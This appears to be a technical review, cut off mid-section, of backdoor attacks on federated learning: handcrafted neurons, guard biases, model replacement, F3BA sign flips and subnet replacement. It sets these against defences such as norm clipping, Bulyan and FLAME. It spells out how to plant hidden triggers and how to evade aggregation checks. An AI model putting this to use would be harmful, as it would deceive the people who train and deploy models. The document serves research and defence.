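# Model-editing backdoor attacks moved from finished models into federated training

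## Editing a finished model and poisoning a model in training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its answer is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough examples, the network can classify images or predict the next word. The finished model is a file of these weights, and anyone who can write to that file can change what the model does.

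Some attackers use this access to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, a word or a phrase. A backdoored image classifier might sort photographs correctly except that it labels anything with a white square in the corner as a bird. A post-training edit plants a backdoor by changing chosen weights of an already trained model. Researchers have done this by setting individual neurons by hand, swapping in a small malicious subnetwork, altering the numbers that represent a single word, flipping bits in a computer's memory, and rewriting one association stored in a language model. Attacks on models still in training have since used each of these techniques in some form.

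Most of those newer attacks target federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a shared model on private data and a server combines their changes. Editing is harder there than in a finished model because the server averages the edit with honest participants' changes, and those participants then keep training the model.

Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, and clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues point out in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) that nobody deploys a model that has visibly lost accuracy, so the attacker needs both figures to be high.

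### Poisoned data, poisoned updates, edited weights

In data poisoning, an attacker adds doctored examples to the training set, and ordinary training on them creates the backdoor. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, give the example of a road-sign dataset in which pictures of a 30 km/h limit are labelled 80 km/h. Because the attacker doesn't edit the weights directly, they can choose what the model is taught but not which weights encode it.

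A client in federated learning can also tamper with its update, the difference between the model it returns to the server and the one it received. This is usually called model poisoning. The client might train for extra passes over the doctored data, add a penalty that keeps its model close to the honest ones, or multiply the whole update by some factor before sending it.

In weight editing, the attacker works out which parameter values would produce the behaviour and writes them into the model directly instead of training it, sometimes with little or no training data. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, report that recent studies rate model poisoning as a more serious threat than data poisoning. They explain that poisoned data does harm only through the change it causes in the parameters. An attacker who can change the parameters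 directly doesn't need to poison the data.

In-training poisoning covers any interference with data, updates or weights while the model is still being trained. It differs from post-training editing more in timing than in technique. A client who receives a half-trained model can edit it exactly as one would edit a finished model, then submit the result as if it had come from training.

### The supplier and the client

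Two kinds of attacker use these techniques. One is a supplier who edits a finished model and hands it over, such as a firm that sells a trained classifier or an anonymous user who uploads one to a public repository. The supplier sees every weight, can test the edit as often as it likes, and knows that the recipient will get exactly the file it tested. The main risk for the supplier is that the recipient may then inspect the model or train it further.

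A client in federated training has much less control than someone editing a finished model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) set out a threat model that later work has largely kept. The attacker controls one or more participants, such as phones infected with malware. It can choose the data on those devices and how they train, modify the resulting weights before submitting them, and change its tactics from round to round. It cannot control how the server combines updates or what the honest participants do. Model editing is possible under this threat model because the attacker can modify the weights before submission.

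Later papers assume a stronger attacker. Nguyen and colleagues let it control any number of clients short of half and give it full knowledge of the server's defences. Fenaux and colleagues go further and let the attacker see every honest update before it sends its own. An infected phone could not do this, but they assume it deliberately, as cryptographers do, because a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against weaker ones. An attacker could in principle also operate from the server or the network between it and the clients, though Liang and colleagues describe the client side as the most common position.

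Bagdasaryan and colleagues grouped data poisoning with attacks that insert a backdoored component into a "stationary model", and stated that neither works in federated learning, where the server combines the malicious client's model with hundreds or thousands of benign ones. Their experiments used data poisoning as the baseline, so for directly edited weights the claim rested on an argument about averaging. Whether that argument holds depends on how the server averages the models.

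### One round of federated learning

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed federated learning for data that people would rather keep on their own devices, such as the text they type on their phones. In each round of training, the server picks a new random subset of clients and sends these participants the current global model. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and sends back its update. The server then averages the updates and adds the average to the global model.

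The standard averaging rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. In the notation that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues use in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), simplified by setting the server's learning rate to 1, it reads:

w(next) = w + Σ (n_k / N) · Δ_k

Here w is the current global model, Δ_k is the update from participant k, n_k is the number of training examples that k holds, and N is the total held by all participants in the round. Participants with more data get more weight, so a malicious client can gain influence by falsely claiming to hold a huge dataset. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues follow a common practice and weight all m participants equally, so each update has a weight of 1/m.

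McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of separately trained networks works, using pairs of small networks that read handwritten digits. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When both started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average had a lower error over the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated learning starts from a shared model, which is the favourable case. The shared start also helps someone who edits weights. A given weight plays roughly the same part in each returned model, so averaging an edited weight with its unedited counterparts weakens the edit but does not turn it into noise.

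Federated datasets are typically non-IID, meaning that clients hold different mixes of classes or topics. In one deliberately extreme test, McMahan and colleagues sorted the digit images by label and divided them so that most clients held examples of only two digits. FedAvg still worked, though more slowly. Because clients' data differ, honest updates also differ from one another, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

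### Dilution and erosion

Suppose five participants with equal shares take part in a round, and only one of them submits a model containing the edit. After averaging, the global model contains a fifth of the edit, a reduction called dilution. In the next round, the honest participants train on clean data, which may cause erosion, the gradual return of the edited weights towards their old values.

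A small model (this report's own, taken from none of the papers) shows how the two combine. Let e be the fraction of the edit present in the global model, m the number of participants, one of them malicious, and r the fraction of the edit that honest training removes in each round. Then:

e(next) = 1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1 − r)e

The first term is the attacker's contribution, a complete edit with a share of 1/m. The second term comes from the honest participants, who hold the remaining share. They train the edited model they received and return whatever is left of the edit.

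With m = 5 and no erosion (r = 0), the edit builds up from 20% after one round to 36% after two and passes 95% after about 14 attacking rounds, so dilution alone only delays a persistent attacker. Erosion limits how far the edit can build up, however long the attacker keeps going. If honest training removes 5% of the edit per round, the edit settles near 83%, and if it removes half, near 33%. In general the ceiling is 1/(1 + (m − 1)r), which drops quickly as the number of participants grows. With 100 participants and the same 5% erosion, it is about 17%.

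The formula also gives a rough estimate of durability, or how long the planted behaviour lasts after the attacker stops. At that point the attacker's term disappears and every participant erodes the edit, so e is multiplied by 1 − r each round. It halves in about 14 rounds at 5% erosion and in one round at 50%.

This setup favours the attacker because it assumes that the malicious participant takes part in every round and restores the full edit locally each time. That might be true of a few hospitals training a model together, but not of phones. Sun and colleagues put a realistic mobile deployment at ten million clients or more, with the server picking perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round. At best, the server would pick a single infected phone once in 10,000 rounds, and according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, common image and word-prediction tasks converge in fewer rounds than that. An attacker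 in that setting needs many phones, or an edit that works after one round of participation.

The erosion rate also depends on when the backdoor is planted and which weights it occupies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds vanished quickly, because honest updates were still large and overwrote the backdoor's weights. Backdoors planted close to convergence tended to last a long time, because by then honest updates mostly cancelled one another out. In their word-prediction model, the vectors representing individual words made up 94% of all weights, and participants updated only the vectors of words in their own data. A backdoor tied to a rare sentence therefore sat in weights that honest training rarely changed.

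Halving an edit does not necessarily halve its effect, because networks are non-linear. Suppose an edit raises two successive weights on the same path from 0 to 10, so that a trigger signal of 1 comes out as 100. With half of the edit present, both weights are 5 and the signal comes out as 25, a quarter of its former strength. But a classifier outputs only the class with the highest score, and 25 may still be enough to make that the attacker's class. An edit can therefore lose half its size and keep nearly all of its effect, or lose a little and stop working. Its effect has to be measured by ASR, because e gives only the fraction of the edit that is present.

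### Model replacement

If the server is going to divide an update by some number, the attacker can multiply it by that number first. This is model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced as the first general answer to dilution. They write the server's rule as:

G(next) = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

G is the global model, L_i is the model that participant i returns, and n is the total number of participants in the system. The sum runs over the m participants selected for the round. The global learning rate η controls how far the model moves per round, and when η = n/m the rule becomes a plain average.

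Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to end up with. The attacker submits:

L = G + (n/η)(X − G)

The server's factor η/n cancels the attacker's n/η, so the new global model is X plus the honest participants' updates. Near convergence those updates nearly cancel each other out, leaving a model that is approximately X. For a plain average over five participants, the attacker's factor would be 5, and the edit that needed 14 rounds to build up would be completed in one. An attacker who does not know n or η can raise the factor slightly each round and measure the backdoor's accuracy in the model the server returns.

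The factor was 100 in both of the paper's experiments. In the image task, 100 participants, 10 per round, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. The word-prediction task had about 80,000 participants, each holding one Reddit user's posts, and the attacker wanted the model to predict a chosen last word for sentences with a particular opening. A single attacker in a single round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task, while data poisoning failed entirely under the same conditions.

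For images, "backdoor accuracy" meant the share of 1,000 test pictures that the model classified as a bird. All 1,000 were rotated or cropped versions of three photographs held out of the attacker's training, so they are a narrow test of how far the behaviour generalises. The comparison with data poisoning is more reliable because both attacks were measured on the same test. Model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. Model replacement did not always need the full factor either. In the word-prediction task, backdoor accuracy stayed high with factors below 100, which fits the point about non-linearity.

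Model replacement has a weakness: it multiplies the attacker's update, which can make it much larger than honest ones. An update is a long list of numbers, and its size is usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying an update by any positive number multiplies its norm by the same amount. Honest updates tend to have norms within a modest range. When Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds. Their attacker had to multiply its update by 30, the number of participants in the round. To stay under a norm limit of 3 after that multiplication, it would have to fit its whole backdoor into a change of norm 0.1.

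Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated the problem and offered several ways around it. The attacker can train a few honest models to estimate the largest norm the server is likely to accept, and scale the update only that far. It can also split the update among several compromised participants, or add a penalty during training for whatever the server treats as abnormal, a method they call constrain-and-scale. Another option is to choose a backdoor that needs a smaller update, as a rare trigger phrase with a common target word did compared with a common phrase and a rare word. All of these reduce the signal, but they also lose some of the strength gained by scaling.

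### What the server can check

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, had already proved that no rule that only sums the updates with fixed coefficients can tolerate even one participant that behaves arbitrarily, which distributed computing calls a "Byzantine" participant. Whatever the others send, that participant can choose a vector that offsets their updates and moves the sum to any value it wants. Model replacement exploits this. The remedy is robust aggregation, a family of rules that limit, filter or replace the plain average so that a few bad updates do less harm. Five of these rules recur in the literature on edited weights.

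In norm clipping, the server scales down any update whose norm exceeds a limit M until its norm equals M, and leaves smaller updates unchanged. Clipping preserves an update's direction, so a clipped backdoor update still moves the model in the attacker's direction, but by less.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that participants propose for each weight. The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it as discarding the largest and the smallest fraction β of the values and averaging the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how fast training with either rule approaches the right answer when some participants are malicious. Both rules seem likely to hinder a lone weight editor, whose proposed value for an edited weight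 is likely to be the most extreme.

Multi-Krum compares whole updates. Given n updates, of which up to f may be malicious, the server scores each one by its average squared distance to the n − f updates nearest to it (itself included), then averages a chosen number of the lowest-scoring updates. Krum, the original version, keeps only the lowest-scoring update. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their proof requires that fewer than half of the updates be malicious.

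In FLAME, the server first groups the submitted models by the angles between them and discards any outside the majority cluster. It then clips the remaining updates to the median norm for that round. Finally, it adds random noise to the averaged model to weaken any malicious changes that the first two steps missed. Scaling an update does not change its direction, so it does not help an attacker pass the first step, and clipping removes most of the benefit in the second.

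A server may not be able to run such checks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that federated systems may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result, because individual updates leak information about private data. The server then cannot measure distances between updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argued that rules favouring the majority discard what unusual but honest participants contribute, and their own word-prediction model dropped from 19.3% to 16.2% accuracy under a median-based rule with no attacker present. Nguyen and colleagues have since partly answered the privacy objection by designing a version of FLAME that runs under encryption, but the harm to participants with unusual data is harder to prevent.

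An attacker also can't escape simply by making the edit small. Fenaux and colleagues compare attacks and defences by the distance between the malicious updates and the honest average. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work best when that distance is large. When it is small, the server can often remove the backdoor afterwards by briefly training the model on clean data. The attacker has to find a distance in between, if one exists for the defences in use. This measure suits trained backdoors better than edited ones, because an edit may change a few weights a lot and leave millions untouched, so its overall norm is modest but a few values stand out.

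Any edit that a client submits during federated training therefore raises three questions. Does enough of it survive averaging to produce the behaviour in the global model? Does it last while honest participants keep training, and for how many rounds after the attacker stops? Does the update that carries it pass the server's checks?

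## Handcrafted neurons and the federated sign-flip attack

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed that a supplier of finished models can add a backdoor without training anything. They changed the weights around a few neurons in ordinary image classifiers, creating backdoors that worked on at least 96% of triggered test images. They ran no federated tests. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) had a federated client make similar edits, but the client also had to train.

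### Building the backdoor by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results and adds a number called the bias. In most image networks it then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. Such a neuron can compute basic logic. If it has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a single input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, it computes "not". Hong and colleagues built gates like these from single neurons. A trigger is a condition on pixels, such as one being dark and another bright, so in principle an attacker can build a detector for any trigger from these gates.

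The hard part is doing this inside a trained network without damaging what it already does. Hong and colleagues first look for neurons that barely affect accuracy on the task. They set one neuron's output to zero, run about a hundred sample images through the network, and check whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the neuron is a candidate.

They then compare each candidate's responses to clean images with its responses to the same images carrying the trigger. They fit a normal curve to each set of responses and define the separation as 1 minus the area where the curves overlap, so 0 means the curves are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. They keep the 3–10% of neurons in each layer with the largest separation. The curves for these neurons still overlap a good deal at first, so the attacker multiplies the weights feeding them by a constant, reversing signs where clean images produce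 the stronger response, until the separation passes 0.99. The attacker keeps every weight no larger than the largest one already in its layer, because an outlier would reveal the edit.

Finally, the attacker increases the weights from these neurons to the target class's score. The neurons now respond almost only to the trigger, so the score rises sharply when the trigger is present and barely changes otherwise.

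An attacker can take a shortcut in convolutional layers, whose weights form small grids called filters. These filters slide across the image and respond most strongly to patches that resemble them. The attacker can overwrite one to three filters in the first layer with a copy of the trigger, then use the difference the trigger makes to that layer's output as the pattern for the next layer. For CIFAR-10 and for faces, Hong and colleagues instead left the filters unchanged, adjusted the trigger until it caused a strong response at a chosen layer, and edited only the layers after that.

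### The guard bias

Fine-tuning, in which the buyer trains the model further on clean data, could undo the edit. Hong and colleagues' protection relies on a property of ReLU. When a neuron outputs zero for some training example, that example produces no change in the neuron's incoming weights, its outgoing weights or its bias. An edited neuron that stays silent on clean images should therefore keep its edit. The attacker silences it by setting its bias to

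b* = −μ − kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's response to clean inputs, and k is a number between about 1 and 3. Hong and colleagues call this the guard bias.

Suppose a neuron with no bias has an average response of 2 to clean images, with a standard deviation of 1, and a response of about 12 to triggered images. With k = 3, the guard bias is −5. A typical clean image then gives −3, which ReLU turns into zero, while a triggered image gives about 7. If clean responses are normally distributed, about one clean image in 740 still activates the neuron, compared with about one in six when k = 1.

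This protection is only partial. In their fine-tuning tests, Hong and colleagues silenced neurons just before the last layer, reasoning that edited weights further back would then receive no training signal. But in a fully connected network, an earlier neuron also feeds neurons that are not silenced, and the training signal can reach it through those. This may be one reason fine-tuning still weakened their backdoors somewhat.

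### What the handcrafted backdoors withstood

The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and PubFigs (faces of public figures). ASR was the share of triggered test images that the model assigned to the target class. It was at least 96% in every combination of network and trigger that Hong and colleagues report, but they left out combinations where the trigger didn't suit the network or where neither their attack nor ordinary poisoning worked. Accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an ASR of 100% with 50 images, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 doctored examples to do about as well. Editing a standard network took a few minutes.

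Five passes of fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of handcrafted backdoors by up to about 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for poisoned ones. The lowest handcrafted result was 88%, down from 97%, for a checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, and the poisoned equivalent ended at 82%. But with a watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, the poisoned model kept an ASR of 96% and the handcrafted one 92%. Hong and colleagues concede that fine-tuning always defeats a backdoor if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training a new model. This limitation matters more in federated learning, where honest participants may keep training for hundreds of rounds.

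Results were more mixed against fine-pruning, a defence that removes filters that barely activate on clean images. The defender pruned until accuracy had dropped by 5%, and ASR stayed at 81% or above. The handcrafted backdoors did 9 to 27 points better than poisoned ones on SVHN, but 5 to 17 points worse on CIFAR-10.

Hong and colleagues ran two further tests that resemble steps a federated server might take. ASR stayed at 98% or more when they added random noise to all the weights until accuracy fell by 5%, and at 86% or more when they cut the largest weights down to a limit. FLAME also adds noise to the model, so the first result suggests the backdoor might survive that step. However, a federated server has the version of the model it sent out, which the buyer of a model usually lacks. It can subtract that version from what the client returns and examine the change alone. Keeping edited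 weights within the layer's normal range hides them among the other weights, but the server can still measure how far they have moved.

### Flipping signs from inside a client

Fang and Chen's attack is called F3BA (Focused-Flip Federated Backdoor Attack). They wanted to avoid model replacement, whose multiplied updates are easy for a server to notice, so they looked for a small edit that a client could submit without scaling it up. They do not cite handcrafted backdoors. They credit their way of choosing weights to movement pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting the weights that training is pushing towards zero. The two attacks share a technique, but there is no sign that one came from the other.

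The client scores every weight by

S = (w_t − w_{t−1}) ⊙ w_t

Here w_t is the global model the client has just received, w_{t−1} is the one it received before that, and ⊙ means multiplying weight by weight. Movement pruning would use the gradient of the training error, but a single client can't compute that gradient for everyone's data, so Fang and Chen use the difference between the two models instead.

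A weight that grows from 0.4 to 0.5 scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and one that shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. The attack treats the weights with the lowest scores as the least important and selects the bottom 1% in convolutional layers and the bottom 0.1% in fully connected layers.

The name "least important" is slightly misleading, because the lowest scores go to large weights that are shrinking quickly. A weight of 0.01 that hardly moves scores almost exactly zero, which ranks it above every shrinking weight, so the client leaves it alone. Fang and Chen acknowledge in their appendix that the score favours large weights or large recent changes. They offer a second version that uses the absolute value of S and so picks weights that are both small and barely changing. They call the original "directional" and the second version "directionless".

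Next comes the edit itself. In the first layer, the client gives each chosen weight the same sign as the trigger at that position and leaves its size alone:

w(new) = sign(Δ) · |w|

where Δ is the trigger pattern. In later layers the client uses the change that the trigger causes in the previous layer's output in place of Δ.

Consider a neuron with four inputs and weights (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4), and a trigger that changes those inputs by (1, −1, 1, 1). The trigger changes the neuron's total by the dot product of the two lists:

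0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.4

The second and third weights work against the trigger. If both are among the chosen ones, the client flips them, the weights become (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4), and the change becomes

0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4

No weight has grown, yet the neuron responds three and a half times as strongly.

Averaging undoes most of this. Suppose a fifth of the participants return the flipped neuron and the others return it unchanged. The weight flipped from −0.2 to 0.2 then averages −0.12, and the one flipped from 0.3 to −0.3 averages 0.18. Neither weight changes sign in the global model, and the response to the trigger rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a fifth of the way to the flipped neuron's 1.4. If the same clients flip the same weights again, they start from −0.12 and the average moves to −0.072. Under plain averaging, a minority that only flips signs can therefore shrink the weights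 that oppose a trigger towards zero, but can't make them favour it.

The directional score helps the attacker persist. A weight that has just moved from −0.2 to −0.12 scores 0.08 × −0.12, which is negative, so the client may well choose it again in the next round.

In F3BA, the client also adjusts the trigger pattern by gradient ascent, ten steps at a time, to enlarge the difference the trigger makes in the first layer, and flips that layer's weights again after each step. The trigger is a 3×3 square on CIFAR-10 and a 4×4 square on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Hong and colleagues similarly fit the trigger to the network, but F3BA repeats the fitting during training, as the model changes.

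### Why the client still has to train

After the flips, the client trains its copy on a mixture of clean and triggered images. The training objective has three parts: the error on clean images, the error in assigning triggered images to the target class (which is ordinary data poisoning), and a penalty for moving away from the global model.

Fang and Chen give two reasons for this step. The flips make the network respond strongly to the trigger but do not link that response to a particular class; training on triggered images creates the link. Flips alone also produce an update that looks quite unlike those of honest clients, and further training makes it look more normal. When they tried both orders, flipping before training gave a higher ASR, markedly so on Tiny-ImageNet.

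F3BA therefore combines model editing with poisoning. Hong and colleagues connect the trigger to its class by hand, by raising the last layer's weights, whereas Fang and Chen use training to make that connection. The averaging arithmetic suggests that training also helps in another way, because it can move a weight across zero and repeated flipping can't, though Fang and Chen don't make this argument.

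Fang and Chen's claim that training makes the update look ordinary is harder to assess. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its size. If about half of the chosen 1% have the wrong sign, and they are of typical size, the flips alone change a convolutional layer by 2 × √0.005, or about 14% of the layer's norm. The directional score picks larger weights than is typical, so the true figure could be higher. Honest clients in these experiments trained for only two passes at a low learning rate, so their updates may well have been smaller. Testing the attack against norm clipping would be the natural way to find out, but it isn't among the seven defences they chose.

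### F3BA against seven defences

The main experiments used moderately non-IID data and 20 clients, four of them malicious. The server chose participants at random. The clients trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, mostly for 100 rounds. Attack success rate (ASR) was the share of test images that the global model assigned to the target class when the images carried an average of the malicious clients' triggers.

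Fang and Chen compared F3BA with two other attacks. According to *FedSurrogate* (2026), each malicious client in the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) trains on a different fragment of the trigger, and the complete pattern takes effect only in the averaged model. *Neurotoxin* (2022) confines the malicious update to weights that honest clients rarely change, so honest training is less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

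The paper presents most of its results as curves, so the table gives outcomes where the paper prints no percentages. The accuracy figures are for each defence with no attack, with CIFAR-10 listed first. Plain FedAvg reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on the second dataset.

| Defence | What the server does | Accuracy without attack | F3BA | DBA and Neurotoxin on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
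| FedDF | Trains the global model to imitate the clients' combined predictions | 70.0% / 37.0% | Succeeds on both datasets | ASR soon declines |
| FedRAD | Does the same, but trusts clients more if their outputs are often the median | 68.6% / 35.9% | Succeeds on both | ASR soon declines |
| FedMV pruning | Removes filters according to the clients' rankings of their activity, and erases outlying weights | 63.3% / 32.1% | Succeeds on both | ASR soon declines |
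| Bulyan | Keeps the updates closest to the others, then averages the values nearest the median for each weight | 61.0% / 28.9% | Succeeds after adaptation | Fail |
| Robust LR | Reverses the change to any weight on whose direction too few clients agree | 65.6% / 33.2% | Succeeds easily | Fail |
| DeepSight | Groups clients by similarity and discards suspicious groups | 64.3% / 31.1% | Succeeds | Fail |
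| CRFL | Limits the global model's norm, adds noise, and takes a vote among noisy copies | Not listed | Near 100% with little noise; stopped by more | Fail with little noise |

The first three defences stopped none of the attacks on CIFAR-10, so F3BA's lead against them comes from Tiny-ImageNet. That lead is hard to interpret because Fang and Chen report in their appendix that DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet even against plain FedAvg when the server picked clients at random. DBA's own tests had included the attackers in every round, which is less realistic. But since DBA failed without any defence in place, its failure against Bulyan or DeepSight is not evidence that those defences work.

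Robust LR counts votes on the direction of each weight's change, so it has trouble with F3BA, which flips few weights. The share of reversed changes therefore stayed close to its level under plain FedAvg, whereas DBA raised it noticeably. DeepSight's weakness is that its groupings become unstable when clients' data vary a lot.

Bulyan put up the most resistance. With 20 updates and an allowance for four malicious ones, it keeps the 12 updates closest to the rest and then, for each weight separately, averages only the four values nearest the median. A large weight with its sign reversed is unlikely to be among those four. The directional version of F3BA failed here, and the attackers had to switch to the directionless score and penalise distance from the global model more heavily. Fang and Chen then varied the number of attackers while Bulyan went on allowing for four. After 100 rounds the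 ASR was:

| Malicious clients out of 20 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 61.2% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 100.0% |

An ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 means there is no backdoor, because about a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. Bulyan therefore stopped two attackers on that dataset but not four, the number it was set up to tolerate. Small differences in clean accuracy mean little in these tests, since Bulyan's model scored higher on CIFAR-10 with two attackers (66.3%) than with none (61.0%).

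CRFL could stop F3BA, but only with enough noise to reduce the model's accuracy by nearly half. Fang and Chen recommend Bulyan or CRFL to operators who can accept lower accuracy.

All of this assumes that attackers make up a fifth of the clients. Fang and Chen also ran a test with four malicious clients among 100, in which the server picked 40 clients per round and used no defence except averaging. After 25 rounds, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 12.4%, barely above the rate without a backdoor. After 100 rounds, it was 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 24.4% and 30.1% for DBA. The larger share of honest clients slowed the attack a good deal but did not stop it. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs federated attacks under one standard protocol, found that several popular attacks were less effective than earlier work had reported, and it recommends a large pool of clients as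 a protection.

These experiments don't measure durability, because the malicious clients remain in the pool throughout. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, including Chen, studied durability in *A3FL* (2023). They argue that F3BA fits its trigger to the malicious client's own model and ignores how the global model will change, so it needs more compromised clients and its backdoor fades sooner. Their attack chooses a trigger that still works on a copy of the model trained to unlearn it. They report that, with 100 clients and 10 per round, it beat F3BA and three other attacks by up to ten times against defences that included norm clipping, the median and Krum.

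### How much the flips contribute

F3BA combines three things (poisoned training, sign flips and an adjustable trigger), and only the flips are a weight edit. Fang and Chen separated them in a test against CRFL. The ASR figures were:

| Dataset and round | Training only | Training and flips | Training, flips and adjusted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, round 50 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, round 100 | 84.5% | 85.6% | 98.8% |
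| Tiny-ImageNet, round 50 | 50.8% | 71.4% | 98.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, round 100 | 65.5% | 67.5% | 99.9% |

In three of the four rows, the flips add one or two points. The exception is Tiny-ImageNet at round 50, where they add almost 21, but by round 100 training alone reaches nearly the same level. On this evidence, the flips may speed up a backdoor on a harder task but do little to raise the level it eventually reaches. Adjusting the trigger, which doesn't edit the model, adds between 10 and 32 points.

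The table has no row for training with an adjusted trigger and no flips, so we can't tell whether the trigger would work as well without them. F3BA's success against the seven defences therefore isn't strong evidence that edited weights survive federated training. DBA and Neurotoxin both used fixed triggers, so comparing F3BA with them doesn't isolate the effect of the flips either.

### Would a guard bias survive averaging?

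F3BA has no equivalent of the guard bias. Honest clients can still change its edited weights, and the attack relies on their training changing those weights very little. A guard bias would be stronger in principle. If the edited neurons were inactive on every client's clean data, honest training would erode the edits at a rate close to zero.

There seems to be no published test of this in federated training, so what follows is inference. The main obstacle is that averaging dilutes the guard along with everything else. Suppose one participant in five submits the neuron from the earlier example, which has clean responses averaging 2 and a guard bias of −5. Ignoring the other edited weights, the bias in the global model is −1. The average clean response is then 1, and about 84% of clean images still activate the neuron, so honest clients will train it like any other.

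A fifth of a guard bias therefore gives hardly any protection. To keep the neuron silent on about 98% of clean images, the global bias would have to reach −4, which is 80% of the edit. A client that took part in every round could achieve this in eight rounds if honest training removed none of the edit, but honest training can remove it until the neuron falls silent. Model replacement could install the whole guard at once, but the update would be conspicuously large.

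Non-IID data would make the attack even harder, because the attacker has to estimate μ and σ from the images on its own device. A neuron that is inactive on those images may respond to classes that are rare among them.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) come closest to a federated test in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*. Like Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they argue that backdoors built for finished models do not survive averaging. Their single malicious client looks for neurons that respond to the trigger and whose weights have hardly changed over several rounds. It freezes the rest of the network and trains the backdoor into those neurons alone. It also feeds them random noise during training and minimises the training signal that the noise produces, to try to make other clients' data disturb them less. It then manually increases the weights along the paths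 most closely tied to the trigger.

The method has the same aim as the guard bias, but it reduces the training signal by optimisation instead of cutting it to zero with a threshold. Shi and colleagues report that their attack, using about 10% of the neurons, had success rates above 90% in retinal disease detection and face recognition. In a loan-status task, it lowered clean accuracy by about 4.3%, compared with 21.3% for an earlier method. These results make it plausible that a backdoor in quiet neurons can survive averaging, although the backdoor they tested was largely trained.

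Being inactive on clean data can also make a guarded neuron easy to find. *FLAIN* (Ding, 2024) proposes a defence that runs after federated training has finished. It uses a separate set of clean data to find neurons with low activation, then reverses the changes that training made to their weights, raising the activation threshold step by step until accuracy starts to fall. Guarded neurons match that search criterion exactly. Hong and colleagues' backdoor did well against fine-pruning, but that is little evidence that it would withstand FLAIN, because the test pruned convolutional filters, which they had deliberately chosen to be active on clean images, while the guarded neurons were in the fully connected layers. Shi and colleagues found that fine-pruning weakened their own backdoor, but they considered the resulting loss of accuracy unacceptable.

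## Subnet replacement by a client and by the server

To handcraft a backdoor, an attacker first has to find neurons the network can spare and measure how they respond to the trigger. In subnet replacement, the attacker instead trains a tiny network to recognise the trigger, then writes it over a few neurons in each layer of the victim model without checking what those neurons were doing. Qi, Zhu and colleagues introduced the attack for finished models in *Subnet Replacement* (2021). In *DABS* (2023), Sun, Li and colleagues ran it in federated training, where it worked almost perfectly from the server but often failed from a client.

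### A detector one neuron wide

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, worked the method out in full. The backdoor subnet is a network in its own right. It runs through all the victim's hidden layers, but it usually has only one neuron in each, or one channel in a convolutional layer (a channel is the output of one filter). It ends in a single number. The attacker trains it to minimise the average of

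(S(x) − 0)² + λ · (S(T(x)) − a)²

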